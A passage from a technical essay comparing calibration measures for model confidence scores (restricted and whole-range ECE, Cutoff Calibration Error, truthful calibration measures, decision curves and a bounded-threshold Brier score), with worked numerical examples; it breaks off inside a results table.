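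Developers who publish restricted scores could also choose the interval where their model scores best. Model A has a restricted error of 0 below 0.9, and model B has a restricted error of 0 from 0.8 upwards. Both developers could truthfully advertise perfect calibration "in the range that matters", and a buyer could not compare the two claims. Whole-range ECE prevents developers from choosing the interval, although they can still choose the bins. Agreeing on one standard interval would also make the scores comparable, but they would not be useful to anyone whose threshold lies outside it.

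### Confidence that covers many bins

A low calibration error is of limited use if the model gives nearly every answer the same confidence. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point with 14 openly available language models and three tasks: fixing bugs, repairing security vulnerabilities, and revising code in response to reviewers' comments. They derived confidence scores from token probabilities in several ways, then applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve (a logistic regression) to convert each raw score into an estimated probability of being right.

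Lin and colleagues report bin coverage along with ECE and the Brier score. Bin coverage is how many of ten equal-width bins contain at least one confidence value. They argue that confidence should be informative over a wide range, so that users can apply different thresholds to different decisions rather than choose from a few possible cut-offs.

The two confidence measures that average over all the tokens in an answer usually produced confidences in only two or three bins, and in many cases only one. Lin and colleagues call the latter "single bin collapse" and disregard the ECE of such a model, since its confidence can't distinguish one answer from another. The problem is easy to miss from the ECE alone. For bug fixes by CodeLlama-70B that had to match the reference fix exactly, the length-corrected probability of the whole answer had an ECE of 0.03, with confidences in only two bins. The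 probability of the least likely token had a slightly worse ECE of 0.04 but a better Brier score (0.20 against 0.24). Its confidences also covered eight bins, which gives users far more information for telling answers apart.

Lin and colleagues then withheld all fixes below a chosen confidence threshold and checked how many of the rest were right. With the two averaging measures, no fix had a confidence above 0.44, so a developer who required at least a 0.6 chance of a fix being right would have accepted none. Measures that focus on the least likely tokens, with a separate Platt curve for each cluster of similar code, supported thresholds up to 0.73.

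This is a good argument against judging a model by its ECE alone, but a weaker one for scoring the whole range. A single stray prediction can cover a bin, and adding random noise to the confidences would increase coverage. The number of covered bins also doesn't show which ones are empty. In the CodeLlama example, neither kind of measure supported a threshold of 0.9, and a user who needed that threshold would care much more about this than about the difference between two bins and eight. That user would want to know how many predictions fall in the interval of interest, which an evaluator can easily publish next to a restricted score.

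### An average that fits nobody

Supporters of restricted scoring have a strong reply to the argument from many users, which is that average regret may not match any user's regret. The five users in the table have an average regret of 4 with A and 6 with B, but none of them has a regret of 4 or 6. With A, four of them lose nothing and the fifth loses 20. A hospital in the fifth group gains nothing from A's better average. ECE is even further from any user's situation, because its weights are unrelated to how many people have thresholds at each confidence.

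Hegazy and colleagues offer a way to score a model for one user without choosing intervals of the confidence scale. They use a utility function $u$, which gives the user's benefit or loss from acting on a forecast once the outcome is known. The user can calculate the expected utility in each case from the forecast. The utility calibration error is the largest absolute average difference between expected and realised utility over all intervals of expected utility, with cases outside the interval counted as zero.

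For the user with a threshold of 0.9, B gives the smaller error in expected loss. With A, the user expects an average loss of 0.045 per accepted answer, which is 0.9 times a 5% chance of being wrong, but the actual average is 0.18. Accepted answers make up a fifth of all answers, so the error is $0.2\times0.135=0.027$. With B, the loss on accepted answers is exactly what the user expects. The error is 0.006, and it arises only because B is overconfident at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, so the user sends slightly fewer right answers to review than expected. B's overconfidence below the threshold therefore still counts, but only as far as it affects this user's losses.

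For a group of users, Hegazy and colleagues take the worst error over all their utility functions rather than the average. The score therefore reflects a real user instead of an average one who doesn't exist, but a single unusual user can determine it. The evaluator must also specify the utility functions, or at least the class they belong to, and a developer who doesn't know its customers may find this no easier than choosing an interval.

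### Cutoff Calibration Error

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, take the worst case over intervals of the confidence scale itself. They observe that a doctor rarely needs to tell a risk of 73% from one of 74%, but does need to know whether a patient is above a limit such as 80%, where urgent treatment might begin. Write $f(X)$ for the forecast on input $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. (For confidence in an answer, the event is that the answer is right.) The Cutoff Calibration Error is

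$$\Delta_{\mathrm{Cutoff}}(f)=\sup_{I}\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in I\}\bigr]\Bigr|,$$

where $I$ runs over all intervals of the scale and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for forecasts inside the interval and 0 for the rest. The symbol $\sup$ means, in effect, the largest value.

A user with threshold $\tau$ accepts exactly the answers whose confidence lies in $[\tau,1]$. The average for that interval is the difference between the number of correct answers among those accepted and the number the user expected, divided by the total number of answers. Other intervals matter when a user considers moving the threshold. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the decision only for answers between these values, so the error in that interval shows whether the confidence values behind the change are accurate. The score is the largest error over all intervals, so the error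 at any user's threshold is no greater than the score.

For A, the largest value is $0.2\times0.15=0.03$, which comes from any interval that contains 0.95. For B, it is $3\times0.2\times0.10=0.06$, which comes from an interval that contains 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75. These values equal the two models' ECEs because the gaps within each model all have the same sign and so can't cancel. The gaps can cancel in a third invented model, C, which also makes 200 predictions at each level. Its accuracies from the lowest confidence to the highest are 0.65, 0.55, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.95.

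| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| The same, only intervals starting at 0.9 or above | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

C is alternately underconfident and overconfident by 0.10 at its four lower levels. ECE adds up the four gaps, but in a signed average over an interval, opposite gaps cancel, so no interval's average is larger than a single level's, 0.02. C is therefore the worst of the three models by ECE and the best by Cutoff Calibration Error.

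Like ECE, the score ranks A ahead of B, so it doesn't help the user with a threshold of 0.9 choose between them. B's 0.06 comes from a part of the scale where this user rejects everything. Using only intervals that start at 0.9 or above gives 0.03 for A and 0 for B, which ranks them correctly for this user, but the score is then restricted again.

Calibration can also be poor at rarely reported confidences even when the Cutoff Calibration Error is small. If the score is $\delta$ and an interval holds a share $q$ of the predictions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy inside the interval can be as large as $\delta/q$. With a score of 0.01, the gap can reach 0.1 in an interval that holds a tenth of the predictions and 0.5 in one that holds a fiftieth. A user who accepts only the top 2% of answers could find them far less accurate than stated, although the harm averaged over all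 questions asked would still be small. Normalised and unnormalised restricted scores differ in the same way.

### Distance from calibration

In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues proposed a rival measure, the distance from calibration (dCE). It is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu argue that changing a forecast from 60% to 59.999% shouldn't change a calibration score much. dCE meets this continuity requirement, but ECE doesn't.

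Rossellini and colleagues prove that the three measures are related by

$$\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{dCE}}(f)^2}{9}\;\le\;\Delta_{\mathrm{Cutoff}}(f)\;\le\;\Delta_{\mathrm{ECE}}(f).$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the signed average over an interval can't exceed the sum of the absolute gaps in it, which can't exceed the sum over the whole scale. To prove the left-hand inequality, they cut the scale into $N$ equal pieces and replace each forecast with the share of positive outcomes in its piece. The new forecaster is calibrated, and its forecasts differ from the old ones on average by at most $N\Delta_{\mathrm{Cutoff}}+1/N$, where the first term comes from the error in the pieces and the second from their width. Setting $N$ close to $1/\sqrt{\Delta_{\mathrm{Cutoff}}}$ makes the total at most $3\sqrt{\Delta_{\mathrm{Cutoff}}}$.

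ECE is therefore the most demanding of the three measures and dCE the least. The left-hand inequality is loose for errors of ordinary size. For B, it allows a dCE of up to 0.73, although the true value can't exceed B's ECE of 0.06. But it does show that a forecaster whose Cutoff Calibration Error shrinks towards zero also approaches a perfectly calibrated one.

### What a small error guarantees

The main argument for these scores is that they limit regret at every threshold. Regret here is how much a user could reduce their expected loss by remapping the confidences with a function $h$ before applying the threshold. For example, a user who suspects overconfidence might map 0.95 to 0.85 and so reject those answers at a threshold of 0.9. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, at any threshold, no remapping, however complicated, can reduce expected loss by more than the ECE.

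Remapping the confidence helps only where the confidence and the true frequency of right answers lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss from a wrong decision about such an answer is the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. Since the threshold lies between the frequency and the confidence, this distance is at most the calibration gap. The average loss over all answers is therefore at most the average gap, which is the ECE.

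For Cutoff Calibration Error, the guarantee covers only monotone remappings, which never change direction as the confidence increases. After such a remapping, the accepted answers still form one interval of the original scale. The answers that switch from reject to accept form an interval, and so do those that switch from accept to reject. The benefit from each of these two groups is at most the Cutoff Calibration Error, so the total is at most twice that. If the remapping is increasing, as any sensible one would be, it just moves the threshold up or down. Only one of the two groups can then exist, so the total benefit is at most the Cutoff Calibration Error.

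Model C shows what the narrower guarantee leaves out. A user with a threshold of 0.8 accepts C's answers at 0.85, which are right 75% of the time, and rejects those at 0.75, which are right 85% of the time. Swapping these two decisions would save 20 per 1,000 answers. An increasing remapping can correct only one of the two mistakes, by moving the threshold above 0.85 or below 0.75, so it saves only 10.

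Rossellini and colleagues consider the stronger guarantee unrealistic. They remark that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. They regard errors like C's as a reason to build a better model rather than to reinterpret its output. Their view is reasonable for a user who sees only the confidence and has no data of their own. A developer with plenty of data could detect C's reversal and fix it, and for that developer C's low Cutoff Calibration Error would be misleading.

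Both guarantees are upper limits on regret, so they can rank models differently from actual regret. Model A's largest regret is 30 per 1,000 answers, for a user with a threshold of 0.95. Model B's largest regret is only 20, for users with thresholds of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, even though B has twice A's error by both scores.

Distance from calibration gives no comparable guarantee, as an example by Rossellini and colleagues shows. An event happens in 75% of cases, and a forecaster who always says 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. Now let the forecaster say $0.75-\epsilon$ when the event is going to happen and $0.75+\epsilon$ when it isn't, where $\epsilon$ is tiny. Each forecast has moved by only $\epsilon$, so dCE is at most $\epsilon$. But the forecasts now reveal the outcome, with the order reversed. Whenever the forecast is $0.75-\epsilon$ the event is certain, a gap of $0.25+\epsilon$ in three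 quarters of cases. Whenever it is $0.75+\epsilon$ the event is impossible, a gap of $0.75+\epsilon$ in the remaining quarter. The ECE is

$$0.75\,(0.25+\epsilon)+0.25\,(0.75+\epsilon)=\tfrac{3}{8}+\epsilon.$$

A user with a threshold of 0.75 acts exactly when the event doesn't happen. A quarter of cases are false alarms, with a loss of 0.75 each, and the rest are misses, with a loss of 0.25 each, so the expected loss is 3/8. Someone who knew the true frequencies would lose nothing, so the user's regret is also 3/8, however small $\epsilon$ becomes. dCE does not reveal this regret, but Cutoff Calibration Error does, because an interval that contains only the lower forecast has an average of about 0.19. Doubling this gives almost exactly 3/8. A decreasing remapping recovers the whole loss here, so the factor of 2 is necessary once such remappings count.

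The example is extreme, since few real forecasters know the outcome and hide it in the third decimal place of their forecasts. But it shows why the two sides disagree about continuity. A threshold turns a tiny difference in confidence into a different action, so a score that ignores tiny differences can't protect people who use thresholds.

Rossellini and colleagues also compared the measures in a simulation with 100 runs. In each run they drew a new value of $\alpha$ and 500 inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, and gave each input a positive outcome with probability $\alpha(1-2x)^2+(1-\alpha)x$. This probability follows a straight line when $\alpha=0$ and a U-shaped curve when $\alpha=1$. They fitted a logistic regression, which can't follow a U shape and so fits worse as $\alpha$ grows, and applied a threshold of 0.35. Runs with a small ECE had little regret against any remapping, and runs with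 a small Cutoff Calibration Error had little regret against monotone ones. The relationship between dCE and either kind of regret was noisy and at times negligible.

They calculated all the scores on 1,000 fresh inputs per run using the true probabilities, which are unknown for a real model. The simulation therefore illustrates the theorems for one threshold and one family of curves, but it doesn't show how well the scores would predict regret if an evaluator had to estimate them.

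### Which scores data can determine

A small ECE gives the stronger guarantee, but in general no amount of data can establish that ECE is small. ECE is defined using the true share of right answers at each exact confidence. If a model gives every input a slightly different confidence, the data contain only one answer at each value, either right or wrong.

Suppose each answer with confidence close to 0.7 has a 70% chance of being right. Now suppose instead that the exact confidence determines whether an answer is right, so that answers at 0.7013 are always right, answers at 0.7014 are always wrong, and so on in an irregular pattern, with answers right at 70% of the values. Data from the two cases look the same, but the ECE is 0 in the first and about $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$ in the second.

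Rossellini and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about any procedure that learns a forecaster from $n$ examples. Unless the outcomes are nearly deterministic, a procedure that guarantees a small ECE for any data source must draw its forecasts for most inputs from a set of at most $n^2$ values. The proof treats a large finite data set as the whole population. In that population, each unrepeated forecast has a single outcome, as in the second case above, and a small sample from it can't be distinguished from a sample from the original source. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for logistic regression and Platt scaling, whose outputs vary continuously.

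Evaluators can still get a figure by binning the confidences, but binned ECE is a different quantity and can depend heavily on the bins. Gopalan and Hu describe a forecaster that assigns probability $1/2-\epsilon$ to an event that never happens and $1/2+\epsilon$ to an equally common one that always does. The binned error is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because both forecasts fall in the middle bin, but close to 1/2 with an even number, because a boundary at 1/2 separates them.

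The impossibility result matters less for models that use only a few confidence values. The ten phrases that Kumaran and colleagues offered their models each occur many times, so an evaluator can count how often each one accompanies a right answer.

Cutoff Calibration Error doesn't have this problem, since it needs only averages over intervals and never the frequency at an exact confidence. An evaluator can calculate it on a sample by replacing the expectation with an average. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is within

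$$\frac{20+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the true value, for any model and any source of data. The constant is large. To guarantee an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% probability, the formula requires about 200,000 answers, though the error in a typical sample should be much smaller than this worst case.

### The loss that remapping could remove

The guarantees so far show that a small calibration error implies little regret. But the error could still be large when no user would gain from correcting the model. Theorists examine this possibility with the calibration decision loss, which is defined in terms of regret. Hu and Wu introduced it in 2024, and Gopalan and Hu describe it. For one decision task, it is the difference between the payoff from the best possible response to the forecasts and the payoff from trusting them. The overall measure is the largest such difference over all tasks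 with payoffs between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of actions. It lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE.

Two models with the same ECE can differ greatly in how much their miscalibration harms decisions. In one of Gopalan and Hu's examples, the forecasts are spread evenly over nearly the whole scale and are all too high by the same amount, say 0.05, so the ECE is 0.05. A user with a threshold of 0.6 makes a mistake only when the forecast is between 0.6 and 0.65, which happens about 5% of the time, and each mistake loses between 0 and 0.05. The user's regret is therefore only about 0.00125, half the square of the ECE. If a forecaster instead says 1/2 every time and the true frequency is 0.55, the ECE is also 0.05, but a single user could respond wrongly to every case, and the calibration decision loss is 0.10.

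Because the calibration decision loss is tied so closely to ECE, data can't determine it in general either. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* therefore limits the comparison to chosen families of remappings. For increasing remappings, its theorem states that the removable loss and the interval-restricted error control each other:

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{Int}}^2\;\lesssim\;\mathrm{CDL}_{\mathrm{mon}}\;\lesssim\;\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{Int}}.$$

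Here $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{Int}}$ is essentially the Cutoff Calibration Error, $\mathrm{CDL}_{\mathrm{mon}}$ is the most any user could gain by applying an increasing function to the forecasts, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

If the forecasts are nearly right on average in every interval, nobody can gain much by shifting their threshold. This follows from the work of Rossellini and colleagues. The new result is the converse, that if nobody can gain much by shifting their threshold, the forecasts must be nearly right on average in every interval. The converse gives a weaker guarantee because of the square, so a possible gain of at most 0.0001 allows an interval error of around 0.01. A large Cutoff Calibration Error therefore means that some user, with some threshold, could do better by shifting it. The theorem doesn't identify that user, and a hospital with a threshold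 of 0.9 can't tell from the score whether it is the one affected.

Whether the loss can be measured depends on which remappings are allowed. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* proves that no finite sample can determine how much loss gradual remappings could remove. In a gradual remapping, a small change in confidence never produces a larger change in the result, but the curve can still cross a threshold any number of times in small waves, and each crossing switches the decision. The loss becomes measurable if the number of separate intervals that a remapping can accept is limited.

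### Recalibrating for all thresholds at once

Developers can repair a model's confidence with isotonic regression, which fits the increasing step function that best matches the observed outcomes. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for any model and any data, the Cutoff Calibration Error after isotonic regression on $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Platt scaling has no such guarantee, because its S-shaped curve may not fit the true relationship, however much data is available. In their counterexample, the original forecasts take only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and even with unlimited data the best possible Platt curve leaves the forecaster miscalibrated by all three measures. They also give a modified version of Platt scaling that achieves the same kind of guarantee as isotonic regression.

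The counterexample shows only that Platt scaling can fail. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with isotonic regression for a few of their models, using the probability of the least likely token as the confidence, ECE changed by at most about 0.03. Bin coverage fell in some cases because isotonic regression fits a step function, which merges confidences that Platt scaling's smooth curve keeps separate.

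*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* has the most useful result for the argument about many users. It concerns the standard algorithm for isotonic regression, which merges neighbouring confidence levels whenever their accuracies are in the wrong order. With enough data, the algorithm produces a single remapping that is, apart from a small error, at least as good for every user as any other increasing remapping, so the developer doesn't have to know any user's costs.

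In model A, answers at 0.95 are less accurate than those at 0.85, so the algorithm would merge the two levels and give all 400 answers a confidence of 0.825. The user with a threshold of 0.9 would then send everything to review and avoid the regret of 20. Decisions for the users at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would not change.

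## Restricting decision thresholds instead of predictions

After isotonic regression, model A would have no answers with a confidence of 0.9 or higher, so a calibration score restricted to that range would have nothing to measure. A developer could also empty the interval without correcting anything, which is the main objection to restricted calibration error. Flores and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the decision thresholds instead of the predictions. Their score keeps every prediction and counts only the losses at thresholds between two limits.

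### Moving answers out of the interval

Suppose the developers of A and B replace every confidence of 0.95 with 0.89 and change nothing else. The user with a threshold of 0.9 now sends all answers to review. This reduces the user's loss on the 200 affected answers from 36 to 16 with A, but raises it from 9 to 19 with B.

| Score | A | A after lowering | B | B after lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
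| Confidence of at least 0.9, normalised | 0.15 | undefined | 0 | undefined |
| Confidence of at least 0.9, unnormalised | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-range ECE | 0.03 | 0.018 | 0.06 | 0.072 |

The normalised score now requires dividing by zero. The unnormalised score is 0 for both models, so it doesn't distinguish the helpful change from the harmful one. Cutoff Calibration Error has the same weakness if the evaluator uses only intervals that start at 0.9 or above. Whole-range ECE correctly falls for A and rises for B because it still counts the lowered answers at their new confidence.

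A developer can also move only the answers that worsen the score out of the measured interval. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.92, of which 98 are right, and another 100 a confidence of 0.97, of which 97 are right. Its normalised error above 0.9 is 0.03, all from underconfidence in the first group. Lowering that group's confidence to 0.89 reduces the error to 0. But the user then sends the group's 98 right answers to review, for a loss of 9.8, when accepting the group would have meant a loss of 1.8.

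A team may unintentionally select a model that is rarely confident if it trains many versions and keeps the one with the lowest restricted error. Publishing the number of predictions in the interval would show that the interval is nearly empty, but not whether more predictions should have fallen in it.

### Why dropping cases rewards misreporting

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability $q$ expects the best score from reporting $q$. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, because the expected score of a report $p$ is

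$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when $p=q$.

If the Brier score counts only reports of at least 0.9 and gives every other report a score of 0, a forecaster who believes $q=0.95$ expects a score of 0.0475 from the honest report and 0 from reporting 0.89. Lower scores are better, so this rule rewards the dishonest report. Averaging over only the counted cases doesn't fix the problem. If half the cases have a true probability of 0.91 and half 0.97, honest reports average 0.0555, but a forecaster who reports 0.89 for the first half gets 0.0291. In both versions, the forecaster's report determines whether the evaluator grades it.

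Calibration error differs slightly because it applies to a set of forecasts. With unlimited data, honest forecasts have a calibration error of 0, so reporting values outside the interval can at best match them. In a finite test, honest forecasts have some error by chance. If 200 answers each have a 0.95 chance of being right, the share of right answers will typically differ from 0.95 by about 0.012. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can remove this error by reporting 0.89 for every answer, which is outside the interval.

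### Selecting cases by their outcome

Weather and economic forecasters face a similar problem when people judge them only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) names this practice and shows its effect in a simulation. In each case, the outcome has a normal distribution with a variance of 2/3 and a mean that varies from case to case. Over all cases, it has mean 0 and variance 1. The "perfect" forecaster knows each case's mean, the "unconditional" forecaster always gives the overall distribution, and the "extremist" knows the mean but adds 2.5 to it every time.

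Lerch and colleagues scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to forecasts of a quantity. Lower values are better.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

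The extremist is by far the worst over all cases but the best among the 5% with the highest outcomes. A general result that Lerch and colleagues credit to Gneiting and Ranjan shows how much exaggeration pays. For a yes/no event, suppose the evaluator multiplies a strictly proper score by $w_1$ when the event happens and by $w_0$ when it doesn't. The best report is then

$$\frac{w_1q}{w_1q+w_0(1-q)}.$$

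If events count four times as much as non-events, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2 should report 0.5. If non-events don't count at all, the best report is always 1.

Ideal forecasts also seem too low under this kind of selection, as with the 70 rainy days in the earlier example. *Beyond the record* (2026), a paper on AI forecasts of extreme weather, adds that raising the cut-off for a given forecast makes the apparent shortfall larger or leaves it unchanged. An evaluator could mistake this for a limit on how extreme the model's forecasts can be.

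Selecting cases by outcome rewards different behaviour from selecting them by prediction. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who exaggerates runs no risk if the extreme event doesn't occur, because nobody then evaluates the forecast. That forecaster still can't decide which events happen, whereas a forecaster scored by a restricted calibration error decides directly, through its predictions, which cases count.

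Lerch and colleagues nevertheless see no problem with selecting cases by forecast value to check calibration. This is compatible with the objection, which applies only when the evaluator uses the result to rank or reward forecasters, because they can then choose their reports with the interval in mind.

The threshold-weighted CRPS, shown in the last column of the table, fixes this problem. It keeps all cases and compares the forecast probability of staying below each level $z$ with what happened, but only for levels above 1.64. The perfect forecaster again comes first, and the extremist comes last. The thresholds here are levels of the forecast quantity, such as a temperature or a growth rate. Flores and colleagues apply the same method to thresholds on a probability.

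### Truthful calibration measures

Truthfulness is the counterpart of properness for calibration measures. Haghtalab and colleagues introduced it in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024). A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises its expected value by reporting them.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) explains that whole-range ECE isn't truthful either. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards 0 as cases accumulate. A forecaster who honestly reports the true probabilities gives a different number each time, so ECE compares each forecast with a single outcome and is at least 1/3. Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error under ECE or the other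 calibration measures known at the time. Model C could cut its ECE from 0.08 to 0 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.75.

Developers can therefore game unrestricted scores too. But giving every answer the same confidence is much easier to notice than lowering the confidence of a few answers from 0.92 to 0.89.

Hartline and colleagues constructed the first perfectly truthful measure for the "batch" setting, in which the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcome. Most model evaluations work this way. The measure splits the forecasts into two bins at a random boundary $q$ between 0 and 1. In each bin it adds up forecast minus outcome over all cases and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the squared number of cases, $T^2$, and averages over $q$. If the outcomes are independent and case $t$ has true probability $p_t$, the expected value of the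 measure equals

$$\text{(the same measure with } p_t \text{ in place of each outcome)}\;+\;\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(1-p_t).$$

Honest forecasts make the first part zero. The second part comes from chance. The forecaster can't change it, because every case falls in one of the bins and the variances of independent outcomes add up.

If the evaluator in this proof discarded a bin, the sum in the second part would cover only the cases in the remaining bin, and the forecaster could shrink the sum by moving cases out of that bin. Dividing each bin's squared total by the bin's size causes a similar problem, because merging bins then changes the chance part.

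The proof holds however the boundary $q$ is chosen, so an evaluator could draw $q$ only from the interval between 0.9 and 1 and still have a truthful measure. But the measure would have to include the lower bin, where B is overconfident. It would be 0.0009 for A and 0.0036 for B, which is the wrong order for a user with a threshold of 0.9.

Truthfulness is harder to achieve when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, credited to Haghtalab and colleagues, in which the forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 50% on each of the first 100 days, 0% on the next 100 and 100% on the last 100. If it rains on 54 of the first 100 days, a forecaster who honestly said 50% each day appears slightly miscalibrated. The forecaster can get an ECE of zero by also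 saying 50% on eight of the dry days that follow, because it then rains on 54 of the 108 days with that forecast.

Gokul and colleagues prove that no sequential measure can both be perfectly truthful and separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. They also construct measures for which the possible advantage from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows, so the impossibility matters little in practice.

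Truthfulness has a more serious conflict with decision-making. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove that a sequential measure can't be even approximately truthful in every case if it also limits the regret of everyone who acts on the forecasts and gives a small error to honest forecasts of coin flips. The conflict arises because decision-makers switch actions abruptly at a threshold, and it largely disappears when small random disturbances affect the true probabilities. For that case, Qiao and Zhao propose a measure closely related to Cutoff Calibration Error. It is calculated on random subsets of the cases and is based on the largest total of outcome minus forecast over all forecasts up to some cut-off.

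These measures all cover the whole confidence scale. For a user with a known range of thresholds, a proper score built from decision losses is more direct.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers have scored models by the consequences of the decisions they lead to since 2006, when Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis. An article on the method's statistics, *Decision curve analysis*, gives an example in which two models predicted whether a biopsy would find prostate cancer. One was better at ranking patients by risk, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.67 versus 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher risk than a random patient without it. A doctor can't tell from the AUCs or the calibration results which model to use, and decision curve analysis is meant to answer that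 question.

Decision curve analysis compares the models at a threshold $t$, the lowest risk at which the doctor would treat. At $t=0.05$, as Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, explain, the benefit of treating a sick person is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one. The net benefit is

$$\mathrm{NB}(t)=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

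where the positives are the patients with a predicted risk of at least $t$. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a 2019 introduction by Vickers and two colleagues, recommends comparing each model with treating nobody and with treating everybody.

For confidence in answers, a true positive is an accepted right answer and a false positive is an accepted wrong one. At a threshold of 0.9, each accepted wrong answer cancels nine right ones. Model A has a net benefit of $(160-9\times40)/1000=-0.20$, so the user would do better to accept nothing. Model B has a net benefit of 0.10. If the developers lower the top confidences to 0.89, both values become 0, which is a gain for A and a loss for B, so net benefit doesn't reward emptying the interval in itself.

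A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because people weigh errors differently. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the threshold as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. Comparing two models' curves shows which model is better at each threshold, but if the curves cross, anyone who must choose a single model still needs a way to combine the results across thresholds.

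### An objection to the Brier score

The Brier score weights all decision thresholds from 0 to 1 equally. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains this with a theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989. Every sufficiently regular proper score for yes/no events is a weighted sum of decision losses over thresholds, and every such sum is a proper score. These scores differ only in the weight they give each threshold. This makes restricting the thresholds a natural repair, since an evaluator can set any threshold's weight to zero and the score remains proper.

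The Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, which suits few real users. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compared tests and models in four common clinical scenarios and found that the Brier score gave inappropriate results in each. Flores and colleagues take its main point to be that the score averages over thresholds no clinician would use. A doctor deciding on a biopsy might use a threshold of 5% or 20% cancer risk, but is unlikely to use 90%. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) also objects that the Brier score gives a 90% threshold the same weight as a 5% one, even for someone who uses only one of them.

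Assel and colleagues concluded that evaluators should use net benefit instead of the Brier score. Flores and colleagues accepted this criticism of it but kept the Brier score, averaging losses only over thresholds that people might plausibly use.

### Deriving the bounded-threshold score

Let the thresholds range from $a$ to $b$, and let $\mathrm{clip}(s)$ be the point in $[a, b]$ nearest to the confidence $s$. If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.9 and a confidence of 0.95 is unchanged.

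At threshold $c$, a wrong answer costs the user $c$ if $s\ge c$ and nothing otherwise. Adding up its costs over all thresholds between the limits gives

$$\int_a^{\mathrm{clip}(s)}c\,dc=\tfrac12\bigl[\mathrm{clip}(s)^2-a^2\bigr].$$

A right answer costs $1-c$ if $s<c$, which adds up to

$$\int_{\mathrm{clip}(s)}^{b}(1-c)\,dc=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-\mathrm{clip}(s))^2-(1-b)^2\bigr].$$

If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then $\mathrm{clip}(y)$ is $b$ or $a$, and one expression covers both cases: half of $(y-\mathrm{clip}(s))^2-(y-\mathrm{clip}(y))^2$. The bounded-threshold Brier score leaves out the factor of one half and averages over answers and thresholds:

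$$\mathrm{BS}_{[a,b]}=\frac{1}{b-a}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\mathrm{clip}(s))^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\mathrm{clip}(y))^2\bigr]\Bigr).$$

An evaluator can calculate this score with two calls to a Brier score function, one on the clipped confidences and one on the clipped outcomes. With limits of 0 and 1, the second term is zero and the result is the usual Brier score.

Flores and colleagues state as a theorem that this formula equals the user's mean regret. They measure regret against perfect foresight, which would incur no cost, so regret is the full cost of the user's errors. With error costs of $c$ and $1-c$, however, the formula gives twice the mean regret, and the proof in their appendix ends with this factor of two. *Every pooling rule has its world* likewise gives the Brier score a weight of 2 at every threshold. The factor doesn't affect rankings, but converting the score into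 money requires halving it first.

Flores and colleagues applied the score to Assel and colleagues' scenario, using a million simulated patients. Six of the eight tests show the pattern. Higher net benefit and lower scores are better.

| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Bounded-threshold Brier score, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
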